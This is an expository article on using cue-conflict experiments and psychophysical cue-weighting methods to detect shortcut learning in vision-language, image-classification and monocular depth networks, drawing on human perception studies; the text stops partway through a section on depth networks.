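# Cue-Conflict Experiments as a Black-Box Test for Shortcuts in Vision and Language Models

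## Cues, shortcuts and black-box experiments

A cue-conflict experiment takes two sources of information that normally agree, makes them point to different answers, and records which answer the observer gives. Perception researchers developed the method to study people, and machine-learning researchers now use it on neural networks that classify images, judge distances or answer questions in text. They use it because a network can reach correct answers in a way nobody intended, and the correct answers alone don't reveal this.

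One question in *CueClash* (Dan, 2026), a benchmark of computer-rendered scenes, is, for example, whether a pink cube is narrow enough to pass between a purple cylinder and an orange sphere. It is, since the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85. But the cube is nearer to the camera than the gap, so it looks too wide in the image, where it spans 132 pixels and the gap only 60. Dan tested three vision-language models (models that take images and text and answer in text) at low reasoning effort: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. All three answered that the cube does not fit when shown the image, but that it does when given a to-scale map of the same scene from above.

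The image tests whether an answer is based on widths in the picture or widths in the scene. In most photographs, both lead to the same answer. A single wrong answer could be a random error, so the experiments use hundreds of such images.

### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is a feature of the input that carries information about the answer, such as an object's width in pixels or its height in the image. Some cues are more reliable than others. Lawrence, Thomas and Dougherty (2018), in *Long-term serial position effects in cue-based inference*, give the usual definition of cue validity as the proportion of times a cue picks out the right option when it discriminates between the options. Pairs of objects at the same height in a photograph are therefore excluded when calculating the validity of the height cue. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*,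 measured cue validity in real photographs with depth-sensor readings. The lower object was closer to the camera in 76.3% of pairs that differed enough in height, and the larger object was closer in 58.1% of pairs that differed enough in apparent size.

Cue-conflict experiments measure what the psychologist Egon Brunswik called "cue utilization", the correlation between a cue and the observer's judgement. He distinguished this from the cue's "ecological validity", its correlation with the true state of affairs, as Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience*. Somebody guessing a stranger's age, for example, may rely on clothing even if clothing is a poor guide.

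The intended cue is the information that the task is meant to test. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses some other cue, works on ordinary test data, and fails when that cue misleads. This version of the idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to random guessing, because it had learned to classify by position.

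At least three rules would have solved the original task: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training images marks shape as the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", so calling a rule a shortcut requires first deciding what the task is for. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken the position shortcut, so the rule a network learns depends on its design as well as its data.

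Animals also use shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues repeat an anecdote, known to them only from a personal communication, about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, even though rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

### Why ordinary accuracy cannot separate two cues

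On ordinary data, a rule that is always right and a rule that always follows a cue of validity *v* give the same answer on a share *v* of the items, so their scores can differ by at most 1 − *v*. With a validity of 99%, that is one percentage point, which a test of a few hundred items cannot reliably detect. High validities are plausible, since the picture cues for four spatial relations agreed with the truth on 82 to 99% of candidate statements when Dan placed objects at random.

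Published benchmarks have the same problem. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung et al., 2026) sorted the depth questions in two of them by whether the farther object is also higher in the image. In EmbSpatial-Bench, 976 questions fit that pattern, 129 go against it, and 101 have heights too similar to classify. A program that used only height would therefore be right on 88% of the questions where the heights clearly differ. Real models also make other mistakes, so a middling score may come from a model that judges depth imperfectly or from one that judges height well and uses nothing else.

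Models with the same training and the same score cannot be trusted to use the same cues. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compared models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values. The models performed equally well on data held back from training but differed on stress tests, inputs designed to probe one behaviour. The researchers found this in vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction.

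### Psychophysics and black-box access

Psychophysics is the quantitative study of how responses depend on controlled stimuli. *PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016) applied it to image-recognition software as an alternative to summary scores. The experimenter changes one property of the stimulus in steps, plots the response at each step, and looks for the point at which recognition fails. In experiments with cues, the standard result is a cue weight, the share of a change in one cue that appears in the observer's estimate.

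Vincent, Maertens and Aguilar (2024), in *What Fechner could not do*, call their field's method a black-box approach, in which researchers vary a stimulus *S*, record a response *R*, and try to find the function *R* = *f*(*S*). They also point out that the responses may not reveal the internal scales behind them. In a common task, where people adjust one patch until it looks as light as another, infinitely many pairs of internal brightness scales would produce the same adjustments.

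For AI systems, the term "black-box" describes what a developer lets an outsider do. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds full access to the weights (the numbers set by training), the activations (the values computed for a given input) and the gradients, along with the ability to retrain the system. Grey-box access covers everything in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

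Even common ways of testing models can require more than black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next words, as grey-box information. By that standard, part of Min and colleagues' work goes beyond black-box access, because they compare a model's scores for "Yes" and "No" on their synthetic images. Dan's shortcut measure needs only the model's answers.

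### Four kinds of test

Suppose a tester receives the star-and-moon network without knowing how it was trained. A star at the top right is a cue-consistent item, because shape and position both indicate "star". A correct answer doesn't show which cue the network used, but the item is still needed because a network that fails it cannot do the task, and its errors on other items would be weak evidence about which cue it prefers. A star at the top left, where the moons appeared in training, is a cue-conflict item. An answer of "moon" is evidence that the network used position, and an answer of "star" is evidence that it used shape. The tester learns the network's preference from its answers to many such items.

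The tester could also run a suppression test by putting the star in the exact centre, where position carries no information. The drop in accuracy measures the network's reliance on position. Or the tester could run a single-cue test by putting a shapeless blob at the top right. This shows whether the network can use position alone, which is its sensitivity to that cue.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran all four tests on the same classifiers in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, and the results show why one test cannot replace another. They laid a texture over small photographs of ten kinds of object. In one condition, the texture always matched the object during training. The classifiers then scored 100% on matched images and 11.4% on conflict images, where they chose the texture's category 85.5% of the time. With the texture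 removed, accuracy was 35.6%, about three times the conflict score, so the classifiers could use some object information that the texture overrode when the two disagreed. With the object blurred and faded almost to nothing, they chose the texture's category 83.7% of the time. Park and colleagues call this last test approximate because some of the object remains. Suppression tests generally have this problem, since it is hard to remove one cue completely without changing the rest of the image.

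Single-cue images take even more care to make. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, start with five similar objects, one of them larger and farther away than the others, or smaller and nearer. They position the camera so that the odd object appears to be at the same depth as the rest. From this ambiguous view, they add one depth cue at a time. Raising the camera adds height in the image as a cue, and sliding it sideways makes objects overlap. The simulated part of their collection has 13,746 images with one cue, 21,556 with two, and 1,443 with none, which show how a model answers without depth cues.

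### The balanced design and the shortcut gap

If the correct answer to most conflict items were "false", a model that tends to answer "false" would seem to resist the cue. Dan therefore crosses whether each statement is true with whether the cue is right about it, and puts exactly a quarter of the items in each of the four cells. A model that always answers "true" then gets half of the cue-right items and half of the cue-wrong items correct. A model that follows only the cue gets all of the cue-right items and none of the cue-wrong items correct, so it scores 50% overall, the same as random guessing.

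The shortcut gap *g* is accuracy where the cue is right minus accuracy where it is wrong. Write *Y* for the truth, *H* for the answer the cue indicates and *M* for the model's answer:

*g* = P(*M* = *Y* | *H* = *Y*) − P(*M* = *Y* | *H* ≠ *Y*)

Let *a* be a model's accuracy on cue-right items and *b* its accuracy on cue-wrong items. On cue-right items, the model agrees with the cue when it answers correctly, at rate *a*. On cue-wrong items, it agrees with the cue when it answers incorrectly, at rate 1 − *b*, because there are only two possible answers and the cue gives the wrong one. Each kind makes up half the set, so overall agreement is ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*), or ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2. In percentages, this is 50 + *g*/2, where *g* is the gap between the two accuracies in percentage points. On Dan's medium-difficulty items, GPT-5.5 was right on 96.0% of the cue-right half and 61.0% of the cue-wrong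 half. Its gap is 35.0 points, and its answers agreed with the cue 67.5% of the time. The formula doesn't hold with more than two answer options, because a model can then be wrong without giving the cue's answer.

In a hypothetical example, we test two models on 1,000 ordinary photographs, and height points to the right answer in 900 of them. We assume that each model's accuracy when height points to the right answer, and its accuracy when it doesn't, stay the same on a balanced set.

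| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the cue is right | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy where the cue is wrong | 90% | 18% |
| Correct on 1,000 ordinary photographs | 810 + 90 = 900 | 882 + 18 = 900 |
| Accuracy on the balanced set | 90% | 58% |
| Shortcut gap *g* | 0 points | +80 points |
| Agreement with the cue, 50 + *g*/2 | 50% | 90% |

They would rank equally on a leaderboard. Min and colleagues split the ordinary photographs into those where the cue gives the right answer and those where it gives the wrong one. This could reveal the difference, but the second group is usually small. CV-Bench-3D, their other benchmark, has only 65 depth questions where the height rule gives the wrong answer. With 65 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

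A model that guesses at random also has a gap near zero, so the gap can only be interpreted alongside accuracy. Nor does a large gap prove that a model relies on the cue. Dan notes that an observer who judged the geometry itself, but noisily, would also show a large gap if the cue-wrong items were harder for some other reason. Some are harder in *CueClash*, where every cue-wrong item about whether two objects touch involves one object hiding part of another. Brunswik's objection to laboratory set-ups that artificially create or remove correlations between variables also applies, because a balanced set removes all correlation between the cue and the truth. The gap therefore does not predict everyday error. Model B is wrong on 10% of ordinary photographs and on 42% of the balanced set.

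### Saliency maps and ordinary benchmarks

People often look for shortcuts with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. The four mapping methods that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* all use gradients, so they need white-box access. The researchers added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category and confirmed that the resulting models depended on it. The maps could reveal a visible artefact to someone who already suspected it, but they did badly with the blur and sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations of this kind do contain a significant amount of information about unknown artefacts. Both findings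 can hold, since a map may contain information that a person cannot see in it. A cue-conflict experiment also misses cues that nobody thought of, because the tester must name the cue before building the items, but it shows directly, from outputs alone, whether answers change with the cue. An ordinary benchmark does not require the tester to name a cue, but its average combines items where the cue points to the right answer with items where it points to a wrong one, in whatever proportion the photographs happened to supply.

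## Cue weight: how perception research measures reliance

The shortcut gap applies to questions with two possible answers. When the answer is a quantity, such as a height or a distance, an observer can also give a value between those that two cues indicate. Perception researchers therefore make the cues disagree slightly and measure how far the estimate moves with each one.

### The weighted average

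Suppose you look at a small ridge while holding it between finger and thumb, and you judge its height. Vision gives an estimate *V* and touch gives an estimate *T*. In the standard model, both are right on average but have independent random errors, and your judgement *E* is a weighted average:

*E* = *wV* + (1 − *w*)*T*

Let *s* be the standard deviation of the errors in vision and *t* the standard deviation of the errors in touch. Because the errors are independent, the variance of *E* is *w*²*s*² + (1 − *w*)²*t*². The best weight makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives *ws*² = (1 − *w*)*t*², and therefore

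*w* = *t*² / (*s*² + *t*²) = (1/*s*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

Each sense gets a weight proportional to its reliability, which researchers define as 1 divided by its variance. Reliability depends on the size of a cue's errors, so it is not the same as cue validity.

If vision has a standard deviation of 2 mm and touch 4 mm, the variances are 4 and 16 mm², and the weights are 0.8 for vision and 0.2 for touch. When vision indicates 60 mm and touch indicates 55 mm, the best estimate is 59 mm, which is 4 mm of the 5 mm from the touch value to the visual one. Its standard deviation is 1.8 mm, slightly lower than that of vision alone. Equal weights would give a standard deviation of 2.2 mm, which is worse than ignoring touch.

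Two estimates can be averaged meaningfully only if they are in the same units. Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995) point out in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination* that many depth cues initially give estimates in different units. Motion parallax, the shift of the image as the observer moves, can give distances in metres, but texture gives only the ratios between distances. Another cue has to supply the missing scale before the visual system can average the two. Cues can therefore interact even in an observer who averages, and Landy and colleagues argue that several experiments that seemed to rule out averaging had found only this kind of interaction.

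### The psychometric function

Experimenters can't observe *E* directly, so they ask for comparisons. On each trial, the participant sees and feels two ridges and says which is taller. The seen and felt heights differ for one ridge, the standard, and agree for the other, the comparison. The experimenter varies the comparison's height from trial to trial and plots how often the participant judges it taller at each height. This gives an S-shaped curve, called the psychometric function, that rises from near 0% for short comparisons to near 100% for tall ones.

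At the curve's midpoint, the participant chooses each ridge half the time, so the comparison looks as tall as the standard. If *P* is the height at the midpoint, the weight of vision is

*w* = (*P* − *T*) / (*V* − *T*)

If the seen height is 58 mm and the felt height is 52 mm, a midpoint of 56.8 mm gives a visual weight of (56.8 − 52)/(58 − 52), or 0.8. A midpoint of 55 mm would mean that vision and touch had equal weights.

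The smaller a participant's errors, the steeper the curve, because their answers change from "shorter" to "taller" over a narrower range of comparison heights. Experimenters can therefore measure *s* and *t* by running the comparison with vision alone and then with touch alone. These two numbers predict the weights for the combined experiment before it starts, leaving the experimenter nothing to adjust afterwards.

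### Vision and touch

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published the best-known test of this prediction in 2002. Four people judged the height of a bar that averaged 55 mm. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it through two motorised devices that pushed back against the index finger and thumb. The experimenters could therefore set the seen and felt heights separately, and they could make vision less reliable by shifting the dots randomly in depth.

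With touch alone, the discrimination threshold (the difference in height that a participant could detect on 84% of trials) was about 8.5% of the bar's height. With vision alone, it rose from 4% without noise to 20% with the most noise. Thresholds are proportional to standard deviations, so they can be used directly in the formula, which gives vision a weight of 0.82 without noise and 0.15 with the most noise.

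The participants then judged bars whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm. Their weights were close to the predicted ones at every noise level. Their thresholds with both senses were also close to the prediction, which is always lower than the threshold for either sense alone. None of the four noticed the conflicts. The noise changed at random from trial to trial, so they must have adjusted their weights within each one-second presentation.

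Earlier researchers had often found that vision overrides touch, an effect they called visual capture. Ernst and Banks produced this effect by showing the dots without noise and nearly reversed it by adding noise, which suggests that vision usually overrides touch because it is usually more precise.

*Texture and haptic cues in slant discrimination* (2005) tested the same kind of model on judgements of slant, again with vision and touch. It found that people weighted the cues by reliability but did not combine them in a statistically optimal way.

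### Perturbation analysis

A similar method works for two cues within vision. The experimenter changes one cue slightly, keeps the others fixed, and finds a stimulus whose cues all agree and that looks the same as the altered one. The weight is the change in perceived depth divided by the change in the cue. Landy and colleagues call this perturbation analysis. It works for any number of cues if only one changes at a time. A weight below 0 or above 1 would be evidence against the whole model.

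*Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*, by Landy, Maloney and Young, describes an early experiment of this kind, in which a spotted cylinder rocked back and forth on a screen. To make texture and motion indicate different depths, they carved a cylinder of one depth out of a virtual block full of black balls, stretched or squashed it to another depth, and rotated it. The motion always indicated a depth of 6.6 cm, while the texture indicated depths from 4.4 to 8.8 cm.

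Perceived depth increased linearly with the depth indicated by the texture, and the slope of 0.62 was the texture's weight. When the texture indicated 2.2 cm more depth than the motion, the cylinder looked about 1.4 cm deeper. Random variation in the shapes of the spots reduced the weight to 0.41, and more variation reduced it to 0.18. These figures all come from one observer, Young himself, so they demonstrate the method but are poor evidence of how people in general weigh texture.

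Young, Landy and Maloney (1993), in *A perturbation analysis of depth perception*, added noise to either cue and found that the weight shifted towards the clean one. In some of the degraded displays, the two weights added up to significantly less than 1, and the cylinder looked flatter than either cue indicated. Landy and colleagues suggest that observers were giving weight to other cues, such as the visible flatness of the screen. A tester who measures one weight and assigns the remainder to the other cue would miss the influence of those other cues.

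### Averaging and switching

Instead of averaging, an observer could go by vision on 80% of trials and by touch on the other 20%. The mean estimate would be the same as for an observer who averages with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but the estimates would vary more. For the ridge in the earlier example, the averaging observer's estimates have a standard deviation of 1.8 mm at any size of conflict. The switching observer's standard deviation is 2.5 mm when the cues agree and 3.2 mm when they differ by 5 mm. Switching therefore makes the psychometric function shallower as the conflict grows. In the cylinder experiment, the curves moved sideways and kept their shape, which is good evidence that Young was averaging.

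Experiments on image classifiers rarely allow this check because the answers come from a list of categories, and there is no category halfway between a cat and an elephant. A classifier that follows shape on 80% of conflict images may combine both cues on every image, or it may use shape on some images and the other cue on the rest, so an 80% preference for shape is not the same as a weight of 0.8.

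### Small and large conflicts

Averaging makes sense only when the cues could plausibly come from the same object. In the ridge example, random error alone gives the gap between the two estimates a standard deviation of √(4 + 16), or about 4.5 mm, so a conflict of 5 mm is unremarkable. A conflict of 20 mm is about 4.5 standard deviations, which random error would almost never produce, and it is more reasonable to conclude that the hand is holding a different object.

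Landy and colleagues expected the visual system to discount a cue that disagrees strongly with the others. If five cues indicate a distance of 2 metres and one indicates 20, a good estimator should ignore the odd one. They describe this with an influence curve, which plots how much a cue changes the estimate against how far it disagrees with the other cues. For small disagreements the curve is a straight line whose slope is the cue's weight. For larger ones it bends back towards zero as the observer discounts the cue. Experiments with small and large conflicts can therefore suggest very different levels of reliance on a cue in the same observer.

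Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, explain the bend as a judgement about causes. Their model first works out the probability *p* that a flash and a tone came from the same place, which falls as the two get farther apart. It then mixes two estimates of where the tone came from:

estimate = *p* × (combined estimate) + (1 − *p*) × (estimate from sound alone)

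They tested the model on 19 people, who saw a flash and heard a tone at the same moment, each in one of five positions, and reported both positions. The fitted standard deviations were about 2° for vision and 9° for hearing. If people had always combined the two cues, vision would have had more than 90% of the weight, and they would have heard the tone almost exactly where they saw the flash. The pull towards the flash was much smaller than that, and it weakened as the distance between flash and tone grew. The model explained 97% of the variance in the responses, while a model that always combines the cues explained 56%.

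The evidence for depth cues is less clear. In a version of the cylinder experiment with larger conflicts, the line seemed to flatten at the extremes, but the experimenters did not find the data compelling. Landy and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a linear model held even under strong conflict. They attribute part of the uncertainty to the use of only two cues, which gives no way to tell which one is the outlier. A proper test would need at least three cues, with one disagreeing with the rest.

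Machine-learning studies often overlook the difference between small and large conflicts. Style-transfer images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, are extreme conflicts. A classifier's answers to them are evidence of which cue it follows when the two can't be reconciled, but may be little evidence of the weights it uses on ordinary photographs, where shape and texture disagree slightly if at all. Two classifiers could have identical weights for small conflicts and still make opposite choices on these images. A cue can also lose every extreme conflict without having a small weight.

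Networks can also discard a cue for a reason unrelated to the size of the conflict. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) ran cue-conflict experiments on six vision-language models and two families of robot controllers. The vision-language models changed their cue weights in the direction that reliability requires, but by only 11 to 82% of the ideal amount, and many of their answers copied the text.

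One robot controller carried out the instructed task on 97% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task. In scenes where the layout of the objects also identified it, the controller never carried out a swapped instruction. It had dropped the instruction as a cue in those scenes, where the instruction had added no information. Under the weighted-average rule, the instruction would have kept a weight set by its reliability. A controller from the other family followed the swapped instruction on 28% of the same trials and completed neither task on 42%, so the outcome also depends on how developers train the controller.

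### BayesBench

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, applied these methods to nine language models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick. Their benchmark, BayesBench, has four tasks:

- estimating the ratio between the lengths of two lines
- locating a marker on a line, as a number from 0 to 1
- estimating the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path
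- estimating how long a conversation lasted from its transcript

The duration task uses only text. In the other three, a model gets a text version (a drawing made of characters, or a description of the path), an image, or both. The researchers compare its answers to the combined version with a prediction from its answers to the separate ones:

combined answer = *w* × (text answer) + (1 − *w*) × (image answer)

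*w* = (1/*σ*²text) / (1/*σ*²text + 1/*σ*²image)

This is the formula from the ridge example, with the variances of the model's answers in place of *s*² and *t*². The weakness of this substitution is that answers can be consistent but wrong. A model that gave the same number for every image would have zero variance, so the formula would put all the weight on the image. Ma and colleagues therefore also use a second version, which corrects each set of answers against the truth, then bases the weights on the remaining errors, including any correlation between them.

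GPT-5 Mini's results on the path task show that a model can be accurate with one cue and still combine two cues poorly. On a scale where always guessing the middle of the range scores 1, its error was 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with images alone. If the errors are independent, the best weight for the image is 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.2²), or about 0.25%. The image should therefore have had almost no effect when the model received both, but it still affected the answers.

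GPT-5 Mini was the only model whose step-by-step reasoning the researchers could not switch off, and they attribute its near-perfect text score to that reasoning. It may have calculated the distance from the description when it had only text, and calculated less carefully when it also had a picture. If so, the explanation is not a badly chosen weight, because a weighted average would be the wrong description of what the model did. Human participants can also change their approach between conditions, but the problem is worse with a language model that can work out the exact answer from text.

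Given text and image together, Llama-4 Maverick did better than the best weighted average of its answers to each alone. Doing worse than that average is a sign of inefficiency. But the average is optimal only among linear rules, so beating it shows that Llama combined text and image in some other way. A flexible non-linear model also predicted Llama's combined answers more closely than any linear one.

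### The consistency score

BayesBench also measures whether a model changes its behaviour in the direction that Bayesian theory predicts. A Bayesian observer combines what it sees with a prior, its expectation before seeing anything. In these tasks, the prior is a typical value from earlier trials, and the observer should rely on it more when the current information gets worse or the earlier information gets better.

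Ma and colleagues test five changes that should have this effect: blurring the images by a constant amount, blurring them increasingly over the session, showing the model more of its earlier trials, telling it the range of recent values, and telling it that the data are noisy. After each change, they estimate the weight of the prior again. The model gets +1 if the weight rose or stayed the same and −1 if it fell, but 0 if the weight exceeds 0.9, because the model is then practically ignoring the stimulus. The points from five changes on three tasks add up to the Bayesian Consistency Score, which ranges from −15 to 15.

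GPT-5 Mini has the highest total, 11.9, despite combining text and images poorly. Llama-4 Maverick has 10.9, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has the lowest, 0.7. A model whose weights moved up or down at random would score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.9, so the scores of Gemma 3 4B (3.4) and Qwen 2.5 VL 32B (3.5) could easily be due to chance.

High scores can also be misleading. Because "stayed the same" earns a point, a perfectly accurate model that never used a prior would score 15 without adapting. The instruction about noise also includes the phrase "behave like a Bayesian observer", so a change in the right direction may only show that the model follows instructions.

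### What a good Bayesian fit shows

A good fit to a Bayesian model is, on its own, weak evidence of Bayesian computation. In the simplest model that Ma and colleagues fit, the estimate is a straight line, *kx* + (1 − *k*)*m*, where *x* is the true value, *m* is the centre of the prior and *k* is the weight of the current information. A program written to answer 0.7*x* + 0.15 would fit this model perfectly. The fit would imply a prior centred on 0.5 with 30% of the weight, but the program has no prior and does not represent uncertainty. Ma and colleagues accept that a fit under fixed conditions proves little, so they look at changes between conditions, and they describe their analysis as purely behavioural.

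The same caution applies to people. Ernst and Banks point out that the brain could produce the right weights without calculating a variance. If one group of neurons responds to the seen height and another to the felt height, noise in the visual image spreads activity over more of the visual group. Multiplying the two patterns then gives a peak closer to the felt height, as the formula does.

A more demanding test is to predict new conditions and compare the prediction with those of rival rules. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) did this in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, with four open-weight models and 2,765 questions where a text passage and an image supported different answers. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages with random ones. Since the answers were categories, they measured how strongly a model favoured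 one answer over the other, using its log-probabilities, so the test needs more than black-box access. In a Bayesian observer, the evidence from text and image adds up on this scale:

preference = *a* × (text evidence) + *b* × (image evidence) + prior preference

The researchers fitted *a* and *b* on questions with at most one degraded source, then predicted the models' preferences when both were degraded. The formula explained 69 to 86% of the variance, depending on the model. A rule that follows whichever source the model is more confident about explained 45 to 61%, which is good evidence against pure switching. The strictly Bayesian version, with *a* and *b* both equal to 1, explained only 48 to 72%. The models therefore add up evidence roughly as a Bayesian observer would, but with different weights. Barua and colleagues present this as an account of what the models compute, leaving open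 how the networks do it.

The formula also separates a cue's weight from the strength of its evidence. Some models gave more weight to the image but still followed the text, because the passages contained stronger evidence. Someone who only counted how often these models sided with the text would wrongly conclude that they give more weight to text than to images.

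## Vertical position against apparent size in depth networks

A depth network takes one image and estimates the distance to whatever appears at each pixel. Vision-language models often follow the same depth cues but answer in words. Because a depth network gives a number, an experimenter can change one cue and measure how far the estimate moves, as in the cylinder experiment. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, Van Dijk and de Croon (2019) did this with four networks for driving scenes. They treated each network as a black box, altering photographs and looking only at the resulting depth maps.

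The photographs came from KITTI, a collection of road scenes recorded by cameras and a laser scanner on a car. Van Dijk and de Croon expected only two depth cues to matter in these scenes, an object's apparent size and its vertical position in the image. The images are too coarse for fine texture or focus blur to help much, and the distances are too short for haze.

### Two distance formulas

Both cues give a distance through similar triangles. If an object of height *H* stands at distance *Z* from a camera with focal length *f* (in pixels), its height in the image is *h* = *fH*/*Z*. Therefore

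*Z* = *fH*/*h*

This works only if the observer knows the object's real height. Vertical position requires knowledge of the camera instead. Let *Y* be the camera's height above flat ground, *y* the vertical position of the point where the object touches the ground, and *y*ₕ the position of the horizon, both measured downwards in the image. The contact point is *Y* below the camera, so it appears *fY*/*Z* pixels below the horizon, and

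*Z* = *fY*/(*y* − *y*ₕ)

The second formula assumes that the camera is nearly level. *CHARM3R* (2025), a paper on detecting objects from cameras at different heights, gives a version for a camera tilted by *δ*. It differs by a factor of 1/cos *δ*, a change of less than 0.2% at 3 degrees.

Suppose the focal length is 720 pixels, the camera is 1.65 m above the road, and a car 1.5 m tall is 20 m away. The car is 720 × 1.5/20 = 54 pixels tall, and its tyres touch the road 720 × 1.65/20 = 59.4 pixels below the horizon. Both formulas give 20 m. If we shrink the car to 27 pixels without moving its contact point, its size indicates 40 m but its position still indicates 20 m. An observer that gave size a weight of 0.3 and position a weight of 0.7 would answer 26 m.

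The next test restores the car and tips the camera down by 0.8 degrees, which moves the whole scene up by 10 pixels. An observer that found the new horizon would still measure 59.4 pixels and answer 20 m. One that assumed the old horizon would measure 49.4 pixels and answer 24.0 m. If the camera tipped up instead, that observer would answer 17.1 m. The error grows quickly with distance. A car at 60 m is only 19.8 pixels below the horizon, so with the same downward tilt, an observer that assumed the old horizon would answer 121 m. The tilt barely changes the car's height in pixels, so it would hardly affect the answer of an observer that used size.

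Dividing one formula by the other gives *h*/(*y* − *y*ₕ) = *H*/*Y*. For this car and camera, the ratio is 0.91 at every distance. Driving footage from one camera therefore does little to make a network rely on one cue over the other, except that cars differ in height and the road is not always flat.

### Three sets of images

Van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into others where there was room. A car from the lane to the left of the camera, for example, went into an empty left lane. They didn't know the true distances, so they called each object's original size and position a relative distance of 1.0 and increased this to 3.0 in steps of 0.1. In a control set, size and position both changed with distance. In the other two sets, only one of them changed. For the car in the example, a relative distance of 3.0 would look like this:

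| Image set | Height of car | Contact point below horizon | Distance from size | Distance from position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues vary | 18 px | 19.8 px | 60 m | 60 m |
| Position only | 54 px | 19.8 px | 20 m | 60 m |
| Size only | 18 px | 59.4 px | 60 m | 20 m |

They then averaged the estimated depth over a flat patch on the front or rear of the car. Averaging over the whole car would have mixed in its estimated length, which could depend on apparent size even if its estimated distance did not.

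With both cues, three of the four networks tracked relative distance well, and the fourth, by Wang and colleagues, overestimated it. With position only, all four still responded to distance, though less accurately. With size only, none detected any change in distance, even when the car was a third of its original size.

The estimates didn't respond to size even at the first step, which shrinks the car by only 9%, well within the normal variation between cars. Size therefore had a weight of about zero for small conflicts as well as large ones, so its lack of effect at a relative distance of 3.0 can't be explained only by the conflict being too large to be plausible.

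Van Dijk and de Croon describe these images as having only the size cue available, which is slightly misleading. The car's contact point with the ground is still visible and indicates that the car has not moved, so the images are cue-conflict items. The results show that the networks follow position when the two cues disagree, but not that they could not use size if position gave no information.

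The position-only results also show that size had some effect, because they differed from the results on the control set. MonoDepth, the network by Godard and colleagues, gave more variable estimates, and three of the four networks overestimated the distance. A weighted average of position and size can't explain the overestimates, because the car kept its original size, which should have made it seem closer. Perhaps a car that looks 4.5 m tall disturbs the estimate in some other way.

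### Camera pitch and roll

A network that uses vertical position also needs the horizon's position. It could estimate this from each image or learn a fixed value from its training data. To tell which, van Dijk and de Croon worked out the horizon implied by each depth map. Rearranging the position formula gives 1/*Z* = (*y* − *y*ₕ)/(*fY*), so on a flat road 1/*Z* increases linearly with *y* from zero at the horizon. They fitted a line to the road's 1/*Z* values in each depth map and extended it to zero to find the horizon.

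In 1,892 unmodified KITTI images, van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth's implied horizon moved by 0.60 pixels for each pixel that the true horizon moved. They had expected a slope near 0 or 1. Part of the shortfall from 1 could be an artefact, because errors in the laser measurements of the true horizon would flatten the slope, and that horizon varied by only about 10 pixels either way. They therefore ran a second test in which they knew the size of each shift exactly, because they cropped the same image at different heights, up to 30 pixels above or below the centre (equivalent to 2 or 3 degrees of pitch). All four networks still underestimated the shift. An earlier version of the paper, which covers only MonoDepth, gives a slope of 0.71 for this test.

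Van Dijk and de Croon could test how pitch affected distances to obstacles in only two of the networks, because the other two predict depth only up to an unknown scale. Both of the tested networks gave different distances when the crop moved. Cropping moves a car and the horizon together, so a network that measured from the visible horizon would not have changed its estimate. They conclude that the networks use position in the image instead, but the results would also fit a network that partly corrects for tilt. If a network corrected for 71% of a 10-pixel tilt, it would place the car in the example at 21.0 m, compared with 24.0 m with no correction.

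The results for roll were similar. When the researchers tilted the crops by up to 10 degrees, the road surface in all four networks' depth maps tilted less than it should have. In one example on van Dijk and de Croon's conference poster, tree trunks that lean in the photograph are upright in the depth map.

### The dark lower edge

The position formula doesn't include an object's real size, so a network that uses it should be able to judge the distance of any object on the road. But when van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into road scenes, MonoDepth's depth maps showed flat road where the objects stood.

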